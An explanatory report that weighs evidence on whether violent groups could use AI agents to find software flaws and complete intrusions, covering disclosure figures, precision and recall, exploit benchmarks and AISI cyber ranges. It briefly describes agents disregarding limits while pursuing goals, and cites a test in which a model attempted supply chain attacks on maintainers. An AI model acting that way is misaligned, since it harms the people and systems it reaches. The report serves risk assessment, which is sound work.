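# What is known about violent groups using AI agents to find security flaws and pursue goals

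## What the claim says and how it can be tested

An AI agent is an AI model that receives a goal and a set of tools and then takes many steps on its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent adapts when outcomes are uncertain and acts on its surroundings (for example, by creating files or handing work to other agents) with little or no human oversight. This definition applies whatever the goal is. Some writers on AI risk therefore warn that a violent group could give an agent a harmful goal, and that the agent would find security flaws accurately and pursue the goal aggressively. A violent group here means a non-state organisation that uses violence for political, religious or ideological ends.

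The warning uses terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets a person do what the owner did not intend. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to the "zero days" the makers have had to repair it. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a vulnerability. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares an exploit to a crowbar. It also describes attackers as opportunists who go after known flaws and badly configured systems. An agent could therefore do harm without discovering a zero-day, and discovering many would not necessarily get it into anyone's network.

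### The conditions

For the warning to come true in full, all of the following must hold:

- The agent finds real flaws.
- It turns a flaw into a completed intrusion.
- It keeps working towards the group's aim.
- A violent group can get hold of it.
- Using it is worth the group's while.

Each of these needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers test flaw-finding by giving a model code and checking the flaws it reports. They test intrusion in a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising attack and defence. They test goal pursuit by watching what models do when a task gets long or something stands in the way.

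Access depends on prices, on who may sign up, and on safeguards, which are a developer's measures against misuse (refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans). It also depends on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Whether an agent is worth using depends on uplift, meaning what the group can do with AI beyond what it could do without it. Bengio and colleagues describe the usual way to measure this, an uplift study, which compares people who have an AI model with people who have only a baseline such as the internet.

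In a weaker version of the warning, the group already has a skilled hacker, and an AI model that only speeds up the work may be enough. The agent doesn't have to complete an intrusion alone. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* distinguishes systems that assist a human operator from systems that plan and execute an operation from start to finish. Evidence of assistance is much easier to find, and it can be mistaken for evidence of autonomy.

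### Where the claim comes from

The idea goes back at least to a February 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford, which led to a report by 26 authors from universities, civil-society organisations and the AI company OpenAI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) argued mainly from costs. Once trained, an AI system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, so more actors can afford attacks that depend on that task. Actors who could already attack can do so more often, because they can run more copies of the system by adding computing power. Lower costs also make it worthwhile to attack targets that were not worth the expense before. Software and research findings spread easily, which widens these effects. The report predicted all of this on the condition that defences did not keep up.

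"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report, gives examples that include automated discovery of vulnerabilities and hacking tools that respond creatively when the target changes its behaviour. It also notes that flaw-finding software is dual-use, as useful to a system's owner as to an intruder. There was little evidence at the time. The program that won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, had fared poorly against human security experts, and according to the report there were no known, publicly documented attacks that used AI. In November 2025, however, the AI company Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group a hacking campaign that Anthropic's own coding agent had largely carried out.

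In their 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues discuss terrorists mainly in connection with physical attacks using drones and vehicles. Their hacking scenarios feature criminals. They also suggest that AI might make attackers more willing to act, because it offers anonymity and distance from the victim. Those benefits seem less likely to motivate a group that already kills people at close range and wants the credit.

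*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes AI agents that plan and execute cyber operations by themselves. Dubber and Lazar have in mind agents built by states for coercion or automatic retaliation. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed one. To argue that MAICAs are feasible, they use a standard seven-stage model of a cyberattack, from gathering information to acting on the final objective, and cite AI tools or experiments for each stage. They conclude that specialised tools can already complete every stage except the last with little or no human help, and that the remaining work is mostly to combine the parts.

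"Joining the parts together" is difficult even when each part usually works. If a tool succeeded nine times in ten at each of seven stages, and failures at different stages were independent, the whole chain would succeed a little under half the time. Dubber and Lazar themselves call autonomous action on the final objective the weakest link, and that stage matters most to a group with a cause.

They also answer the objection that autonomous agents are too brittle to cope with the unexpected or with defenders who try to deceive them. They reply that computer networks run on well-specified rules and are far easier to interpret than a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs of 2017, together did more than $14 billion of damage without being able to adapt. This shows that brittle programs can do harm, but it suggests less about whether an agent could work towards a chosen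 aim, since neither program could plan. And if simple programs can do that much damage, a more capable one offers less uplift than it first appears to.

Dubber and Lazar discuss violent groups mostly in connection with leaks. When a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, the tools spread quickly and unpredictably, and Dubber and Lazar list extremists among the kinds of actor who pick up such leaks. They fear that a military AI agent could leak and spread in the same way, and they warn governments against giving one to proxies. They add that a non-state actor might plausibly build one independently, because offensive AI tools are simple compared with nuclear weapons.

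*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a 2026 IAPS report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, gives the fullest statement of the claim. It defines these agents (HACCAs) as AI systems that can conduct multi-stage cyber campaigns on their own, at a level comparable to today's top criminal hacking groups or state-affiliated attackers. A Just Security article by members of the same team sets the minimum at operations that now take roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. An agent that breaks into one badly defended office network falls well short of this standard.

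The report argues that the earliest such agents would cost tens of millions of dollars to develop, which would limit them to the United States and China. They would then spread as computing gets more efficient, open-weight models catch up, and other components leak or become commodities. In an illustrative timeline, a few more states and possibly organised criminals could run such agents one to three years after the first ones appear. After three to seven years, so could most technically adept people with a few thousand dollars to spend. The authors say terrorist organisations would eventually gain access too, and suggest that well-resourced ones might use the agents for espionage, attacks on infrastructure or raising money. They say that the stages are not predictions and that the question needs more research.

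Their starting date is also uncertain. The estimate begins with a 2025 measurement by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that models could complete cyber tasks that take an expert about 80 minutes half the time. It assumes that this task length doubles every eight months, so models would reach tasks that take a month in the second quarter of 2030. The same method gave late 2028 for software engineering. IAPS's later paper cites a British government assessment that the doubling now takes four months, which would move the cyber date to late 2027. IAPS nevertheless kept to "by the end of the decade", and expected the agents to spread to criminal groups and less capable states as costs fall.

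All three texts treat violent groups as a secondary concern. They discuss how the technology might spread to such groups only after covering states and criminals, and they say little about whether a violent group would want an autonomous hacker. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (Subrahmanian, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also a think tank, starts with terrorists instead. Subrahmanian expects no overnight transformation and thinks AI is more likely to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning. His view bears on whether an autonomous hacker would be worthwhile for a violent group, but not on whether it would work.

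### What "accurately" means

A tool that looks for flaws can go wrong in two ways. It can report a flaw that is not there (a false positive), or it can miss one that is. There is a measure for each, with "true positives" standing for the real flaws that the tool reports:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + missed flaws)

Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the tool finds. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) gives figures for two general-purpose coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. Together they had 220 chances to find a known flaw in programs written in C and C++, and they found 131, so their recall was about 60%. They made 407 reports, of which 276 counted as false, so their precision was about 32%. Calling these agents "60% accurate"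 would leave out the false reports, which were most of the reports a user would see.

Test design can also determine a score in advance. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) used a test set in which every piece of code contained a vulnerability. False positives were impossible, so precision was 100% whatever the models did, as the paper states. Measuring recall requires a full list of the flaws present, which nobody has for most software in use.

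Precision and recall matter differently to defenders and attackers. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that many false reports can overload the analysts who must check them, while many missed flaws make an autonomous detector unsafe to rely on. These are defenders' concerns, whereas an attacker may need only one usable flaw and can tolerate poor recall. How much poor precision hurts the attacker depends on how much effort it takes to check each report.

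### What "aggressively" means

This word can mean at least three things. An agent may keep working for hours or days, using whatever skills and resources it has. It may try again or try something else after a failure. Or it may disregard a rule, instruction or boundary that it was supposed to respect.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) shows how one might measure effort and persistence separately. The researchers gave models tasks with simulated building blocks. In one task, the model had to estimate a block's height from unreliable measurements, and the number of measurements it chose to take was a sign of effort. In another, the model built a tower of 15 blocks, which fell at a preset height. The model could then give up or start again, and starting again was a sign of persistence. The researchers warn that a language model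 can also get stuck repeating the same output, which looks a lot like persistence from outside.

Their main measure separates drive from skill:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result possible with the model's own skills − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model used its full ability, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 if it uses what ability it has, while a very capable model can score low if it takes shortcuts. The models tested in spring 2025 are long out of date, but the distinction between how capable a model is and how fully it uses its abilities still applies.

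The block tasks do not measure whether an agent disregards limits. Everitt and colleagues call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for using unethical or unsafe means towards a longer-term goal, but a prerequisite alone does not produce that behaviour. An agent might retry a task a hundred times and still stop when continuing would break a rule.

It also matters whose limits an agent ignores. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users or society. An agent that reliably did what a violent group wanted would be aligned with its user but misaligned with nearly everyone else. An agent that ignored limits in general might also ignore the group's, which would make it less useful to the group.

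### Why evidence does not carry over

Most tests check one condition and assume the others hold. In a flaw-finding test, the model receives the code, while in an intrusion test it receives a target and often a goal that lasts only as long as the test. The survey of security agents accordingly treats finding flaws and completing an exploitation as separate results with separate scores. IAPS points out that an exploit is only one part of an operation, since attackers must also find vulnerable systems, deliver the exploit and move through a network towards their objective.

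The gap between what a model can do and whether a violent group can get it can be just as wide. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which by its account had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and at first gave access mainly to large technology companies. That was strong evidence of the model's skill at finding flaws, but a violent group could not simply sign up to use it. Such a group can certainly get an open-weight model, but being able to download a model is no evidence of how good it is.

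The five conditions are not statistically independent. A generally better model is likely to be better at finding flaws, completing intrusions and staying on task, and falling prices improve both access and value for money. Multiplying the five probabilities is therefore valid only if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. Even then, the product shrinks quickly. If each probability were 80%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of all five conditions holding would be about 33%.

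## How accurately models find flaws in software

The first condition is that an agent finds real flaws, and someone has to check that they are real. In a disclosure programme such as Anthropic's, a model reads a program's code and proposes a candidate, which is a claim that a certain part of the code has a flaw, with an explanation and often a test that should trigger it. Outside security experts then try to reproduce the problem. If they succeed, they rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers, the people who look after the software. The maintainers may fix the flaw, decide that it is real but not worth fixing, or reject the report because they designed the program to behave that way.

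An outside expert checks whether a reported problem occurs, while a maintainer also checks whether it threatens anyone's security, given how people use the program. The same list of findings can therefore have a much lower precision when maintainers judge it than when outside experts do.

### Anthropic's disclosure figures

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software (software whose code anyone can read) and publishes running totals. On 2 November 2026 the disclosure dashboard of Anthropic (2026) showed these:

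| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |

Six firms did the reviewing. Dividing the confirmed findings by the reviewed ones gives the precision:

6,009 / 6,376 = 94.2%

VPNCentral's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws* reports that the dashboard showed 1,726 confirmed findings out of 1,900, or 90.8%, on 22 May. If the two sets of totals are comparable, the firms confirmed about 96% of the findings they reviewed between the two dates. Better models or better filtering before the review could explain the rise.

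*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* found that Codex and Claude Code had a precision of only about 32% on known flaws. The paper counted a report as false if it did not match a flaw on its list, but some of those reports may have described real flaws that nobody had recorded, which would make the true precision higher.

Anthropic's 94.2% figure covers only the findings that the firms reviewed, about 17% of the candidates. These are not a random sample, since Anthropic prioritizes flaws of high and critical severity. The precision of the whole list would be 16% if every unreviewed candidate were false and 99% if every one were real. Neither extreme is likely. As an illustration, if half of the unreviewed candidates were false, the precision would be 57%.

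"Valid" is also a broad category that includes real bugs already reported by someone else and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because they affect code that users' input does not normally reach. Anthropic counts these because the firms finish their work before the maintainers give their view. It calls the result only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though patches take longer to appear. It knew of 629 by November. A flaw in code that nobody can reach is useless to an attacker, so the share of findings that would help one must be lower than 94.2%.

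The 94.2% figure does not cover the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, some of them because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. These make up 63% of all its reports, and the dashboard carries a warning that they may contain false positives.

Models are also less reliable at judging how serious a flaw is than at finding it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update from Anthropic, gives results for 1,752 findings that the company's Mythos Preview model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical.

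The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, enrolled in OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source software, and received its first results in November 2026. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, gives the project's verdict on 45 findings. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were "just bugs", three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong because the recommended change would have introduced the weakness it described. Precision was 91% if any real defect counts and 11% if only vulnerabilities count.

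Curl may be an unusually hard case. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* (2025) that the team had worked through 809 possible issues from two other AI tools and confirmed about 15% of them as problems. He thought most of the easy fixes were done. It is also unclear which model produced the 45 findings because, as far as Stenberg knows, Anthropic does not officially say which one OSS-Scanner uses.

### Why precision is hard when flaws are rare

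Most code is sound, so even a small rate of error on sound code produces a lot of false alarms. Suppose that 1 function in 1,000 has a flaw (a function is a small, self-contained piece of a program). Suppose also that a tool flags 90% of the flawed functions and only 1% of the sound ones. In a program with 100,000 functions, 100 have a flaw, and the tool flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999. So:

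precision = 90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

Eleven out of twelve alarms are false, even though the tool classifies 99% of functions correctly. A tool that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly but find no flaws. For this reason, *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) recommends precision and recall over plain accuracy. It gives 1 in 500 C functions as an example of how rare flaws are in code by experienced developers. At that rate, the first tool's precision would be 15%.

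If 1 function in 1,000 has a flaw, a tool that catches 90% of flaws reaches a precision of 94.2% only if it raises a false alarm on no more than about 1 sound function in 18,000, which is hard to do in a single reading of the code. A second check makes high precision easier to reach. If the first check produces 90 real findings and about 1,000 false alarms, its precision is 8%. A follow-up test that keeps 90% of the real findings and discards 99% of the false alarms leaves 81 real findings and about 10 false ones. Precision rises to 89%, but recall falls from 90% to 81%. The method works only if the second check does not repeat the mistakes of the first.

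### Filtering out the false alarms

*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), from Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, describes early experiments in which older models such as GPT-4 only read high-risk code. This produced too many false positives to use on a large scale. Mozilla's engineers later built a system in which the model also writes and runs a test case for each flaw it suspects, which lets it dismiss those it cannot reproduce.

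Mozilla used Mythos Preview in that system to find 271 bugs that it fixed in Firefox 150. It rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Mozilla bases a bug's rating on recognisable crash symptoms and generally doesn't build exploits to see whether an attacker could use the bug, so a high rating doesn't mean that someone has a working attack. One such bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because the browser has several layers of defence. Mozilla's engineers also found many attempts in the logs to get past one defence, which failed because the engineers had redesigned it some years before.

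Mozilla counts the 271 bugs found but does not give the number of candidates it rejected, so precision cannot be calculated. Recall cannot be calculated either, because nobody knows how many flaws remain in the browser. The count does show how much earlier testing and expert review had missed.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare tested Mythos Preview and other models on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a model told to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. Findings hedged with words like "possibly" vastly outnumbered the solid ones. False positives were more common in languages such as C and C++, in which programmers manage memory directly.

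To reduce false alarms, Cloudflare mainly relied on a second agent that could only try to disprove the first agent's findings, using different instructions and a different model. It caught many false alarms that an agent missed when checking its own work. The engineers also got better answers when they asked separately whether the code had a flaw and whether an outsider could reach it. They still set the system to over-report, accepting more false alarms so that it would miss fewer flaws.

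Cloudflare's team found Mythos Preview's output clearer than other models', with fewer hedged findings and better instructions for reproducing a problem. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, and its team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare's own account does not give the false positive rate.

Models can agree that a flaw exists and still be wrong, so their findings need to be tested. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to find mistakes, unanimously endorsed a flaw that did not exist. A single practical test refuted it. The agents presumably tended to make the same mistakes, in which case adding more of them would not have helped.

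Precision also depends on how readily an agent reports. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* tested Codex and Claude Code on nine live projects or parts of projects in C and C++. Of Codex's 22 reports, 2 were judged false (9%). Of Claude Code's 54, 40 were judged false (74%), because it tended to report suspicious code before fully checking it. On Java projects, the false shares were 32% for Codex and 82% for Claude Code. Codex judged all the reports, including its own, and people who checked a sample of its verdicts found about 94% of them right. Newer models have since overtaken the ones both agents used.

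Models that anyone can run did worse in one small test. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested three open-source models on 224 files, using a local server. All three flagged harmless code as vulnerable, and the researchers call the models' accuracy "disastrously low". The models read one file at a time, so they might have been more accurate with a better set-up, and the result is little evidence of how well the strongest open-weight models would do.

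Most of the filtering described above is automatic, and an attacker with a capable model and some skill could automate it too. False alarms would then protect software less than they did when a person had to read every report.

### The missing false-positive figures

In April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted its release, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie complained that the public had seen only selected successes. Their essay on Schneier on Security, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, acknowledges that Anthropic's contractors largely agreed with the model's severity ratings. But Anthropic had not published how often the model flagged sound code, and they argued that if a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them. They noted that in tests of similar models, the ones that caught nearly every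 real bug also reported plausible flaws in code that developers had already repaired.

Schneier and Lie also expected the model to do best on software that resembles its training data, such as major browsers and popular open-source projects. They expected it to do worse on specialised industrial, medical or banking software, unless the user supplied the missing expertise. Most published results come from browsers and open-source projects, so models may well be less accurate on other software than those results suggest.

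Anthropic answered part of the complaint in its May update with the 90.6% figure, but Schneier (2026) was not satisfied. In June he wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. By September, Schneier (2026) was crediting AI flaw-finding for a record monthly update from Microsoft, with about 972 fixes. That many fixes are good evidence that many of the flaws are real, but they don't show how many false alarms there were. Anthropic's November dashboard still gives precision only for reviewed findings, not for the unfiltered output that Schneier and Lie had asked about.

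### What maintainers receive

Maintainers have dealt with many wrong AI reports. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports in January 2026, after a surge of poor submissions pushed the share of confirmed vulnerabilities below 5%. By April, according to the paper, the share had recovered to around 16%.

Stenberg says that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring of 2026, and that the problem is now "high volume, high quality". He said that more than one security report was arriving per day, twice the rate in 2025, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in May.

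Liu and colleagues analysed 120,918 bug reports that 101 open-source projects received between January 2024 and September 2026. The reports cover bugs of all kinds. Two AI models classified them, and people settled the cases where the models disagreed. AI had discovered the bug in 396 of the reports. Maintainers had confirmed about 26% of these and rejected about 12%, and the other 62% were still undecided. Roughly two-thirds of the decided reports were therefore valid.

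Among the reports that maintainers rejected, incorrect claims were the reason 14 percentage points more often for AI-discovered reports than for others. However, among reports in which AI had played any part, the valid share of those that maintainers had decided on rose by about 5 percentage points a quarter.

Liu and colleagues then submitted 53 reports of their own on bugs that AI had discovered, after making sure that each was reproducible and verifying the AI's claims. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected 2 and had not decided on the rest. They therefore accepted 95% of the reports they had decided on, but 70% of all those submitted. The 95% figure is close to Anthropic's 94.2%, which also excludes undecided findings.

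### Recall and the AI Cyber Challenge

To measure recall, the share of a program's flaws that a model finds, researchers need a full list of those flaws. No such list exists for software in ordinary use, but researchers can create one by planting flaws themselves, as the organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did.

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, AI-based systems from seven teams searched real open-source programs for about 143 hours without human help. They found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, according to the corrected version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The result often appears as 77% because DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37%.

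Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that a team had to prove a flaw by supplying an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. Inaccurate submissions lowered a team's score, so a team lost 6% of its points on a challenge if only half of its submissions were accurate. These penalties dropped one team from second place to third.

The 86% figure includes every flaw found by at least one of the seven teams, so it is not the recall of any one system. Some of the systems broke down partway through the contest. The organisers also supplied ready-made entry points for testing each program, which a tool used on unfamiliar software might not have.

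AI may not account for all of it either. Under laboratory conditions, Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 flaws with a conventional fuzzer, a program that feeds software many varied inputs until something breaks. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, whose inputs must follow more complicated rules. The language models' contribution is therefore easier to see in the Java results.

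The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The total number of such flaws in the programs is unknown, so recall for them cannot be calculated, even in this contest.

Researchers also test tools on known flaws. The 60% recall of Codex and Claude Code in C and C++ programs comes from such a test. For Java programs, *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* gives a recall of 64% for Codex and 82% for Claude Code. Known flaws may be easier to find than unknown ones, though, since somebody has already found them.

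The flaws that agents missed in that study tended to be in larger files, where the agents often overlooked functions specific to the project. For one common type of memory error, giving the agents a list of the project's own functions for reserving and releasing memory raised Codex's recall from 68% to 90% and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%, with no change to the models.

The number of flaws a model finds also depends on how much searching it does. Cloudflare's engineers estimate that a single agent session on a repository of 100,000 lines usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of it before the model runs out of working memory. They therefore ran around fifty agents at a time, each on a narrow task. Someone who can afford only a few sessions will find fewer flaws with the same model.

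## Whether models can complete an intrusion without help

The second condition is that an agent turns a flaw into a completed intrusion. Many real flaws are useless to an intruder, and even a working exploit usually gives control of only one program or machine. The data or equipment the intruder wants may be several machines away, behind other accounts and defences.

### From flaw to exploit

In March 2026 Anthropic still considered Claude Opus 4.6, the earlier model it compared with Mythos Preview, far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to write working exploits for flaws it had found in the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages, and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment, though many of those successes may have used the same few flaws.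 In the next version of Firefox, Mozilla had fixed all of these flaws.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit-writing was hard enough for it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's results on two tests that academic researchers released soon afterwards. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws that Google has fixed in V8, the component that runs web pages' code in Chrome and many other programs. The model receives the flawed program and the fix, which shows where the flaw is, so the test measures only its ability to exploit the flaw.

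ExploitBench automatically checks for 16 abilities, grouped into five levels. At the top level, the model can run any code inside V8, which Cheng and colleagues compare to taking control of an entire browser tab. Mythos Preview reached that level on 21 of the 41 flaws (51%). No other model reached it with the same set-up, though one other model did so on two flaws with a proprietary set-up. Yet every model tested could trigger the flaws, so a model's skill at finding flaws is a poor guide to its skill at exploiting them.

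The second test, ExploitGym, covers 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and many open-source projects. The model gets a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it, and two hours to exploit it. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17%, and Opus 4.6 on 15, or just under 2%. Those counts include only successes that used the intended flaw. Including successes by any other route raises the totals to 226 and 36. The lower totals are the better measure of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but the higher ones matter too because an attacker can use any route that works.

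The ExploitGym testers switched off some of the targets' built-in protections, which probably raised the scores, but the two-hour limit probably lowered them. Neither 51% nor 17% is a general success rate for turning flaws into exploits.

Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In this simulated test, the models had to find the flaws as well as exploit them. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, given eight tries at each, and its simulated thefts totaled $35 million. Real thieves had already robbed all 12 contracts, so each was known to contain a usable flaw, which could not be assumed of contracts chosen at random.

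Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran these tests on its own models, but the creators of ExploitBench checked the results and transcripts. Later models have done better. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench and found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself.

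### What a cyber range adds

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests individual hacking skills with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them. But a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines and take experts days or weeks.

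*CyScenarioBench*, by the security company Irregular, describes models that handle individual tasks well but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, follow a branching plan or repair their own mistakes. A cyber range tests these abilities. AISI uses its ranges to measure whether a model can keep planning and acting through a long attack. It has also tested two open-weight models.

The puzzles are also becoming too easy to distinguish the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length doubles every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of eight, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in the set, which take an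 expert 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt, so AISI could not find the point at which the model starts to fail.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

"The Last Ones" is a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it, though AISI's research paper on the range reportedly gives an estimate of 14 hours. Either would be two or three working days for one expert, far less than the months of teamwork that the IAPS team set as the minimum for a highly autonomous agent.

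Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI says a newer version of Mythos Preview, which it received later, completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to show how much better the newer version was. If both versions were equally likely to succeed and had nine successes between them, the newer one would still have six or more of them about 18% of the time.

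In a long chain of steps, a small improvement at each step can also make a large difference to the result. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, and that the model gets one chance at each. The success rate per step is then the 32nd root of the completion rate:

30% completion: 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 96.3% per step

60% completion: 0.6^(1/32) ≈ 98.4% per step

Raising the success rate at each step by about two percentage points is enough to double the completion rate. These figures show how a model could go from failing most runs to finishing most of them without getting much better at any single step. They are not estimates of Mythos Preview's actual reliability, because real steps differ in difficulty and models can often try again.

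AISI's other early range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial site, including the computers that control physical equipment (operational technology). This is the range most relevant to a group that wants to cause physical damage. In April Mythos Preview could not complete it, but AISI cautioned that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

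Dubber and Lazar had called autonomous action on the final objective the weakest link in their chain of stages. The Cooling Tower results are some evidence that models have since improved at this stage, at least in simulation. The evidence is limited, though, because it consists of three successes on one simulated site with no defenders.

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are also easier than real networks in other ways. AISI built vulnerabilities into them, and the model starts with access to the network, so neither range tests whether it could break in from outside. The model is also not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. But performance was still improving when the models reached AISI's computing limit, so the completion rates may understate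 what they could do.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, by Lin, Jones and colleagues, compared ten professionals with seven AI agents at finding vulnerabilities in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, so at least one agent could cope with the size and untidiness of a working network. But the ranking was based on the vulnerabilities participants found, and finding a vulnerability is much less than taking control of the network.

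### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April, AISI built a series of harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for the hardest. Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

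Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and follows many standard defensive practices. The most important difference is that AISI did not plant a route through the network. The earlier ranges were guaranteed to have a solution, but in Zero Energy a model had to find a route that the designers had not intended, and there might have been none.

AISI tested three OpenAI models. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median times and costs:

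| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an infrastructure fault cut short. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Headlines tended to feature this run, but the model's typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months that AISI had spent on the range. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, AISI spent those months building the test, so they don't indicate how long human attackers would have needed to pass it.

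According to Thesis9, AISI found that the two Astra models treated the range as an open research problem, formed and tested hypotheses, and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

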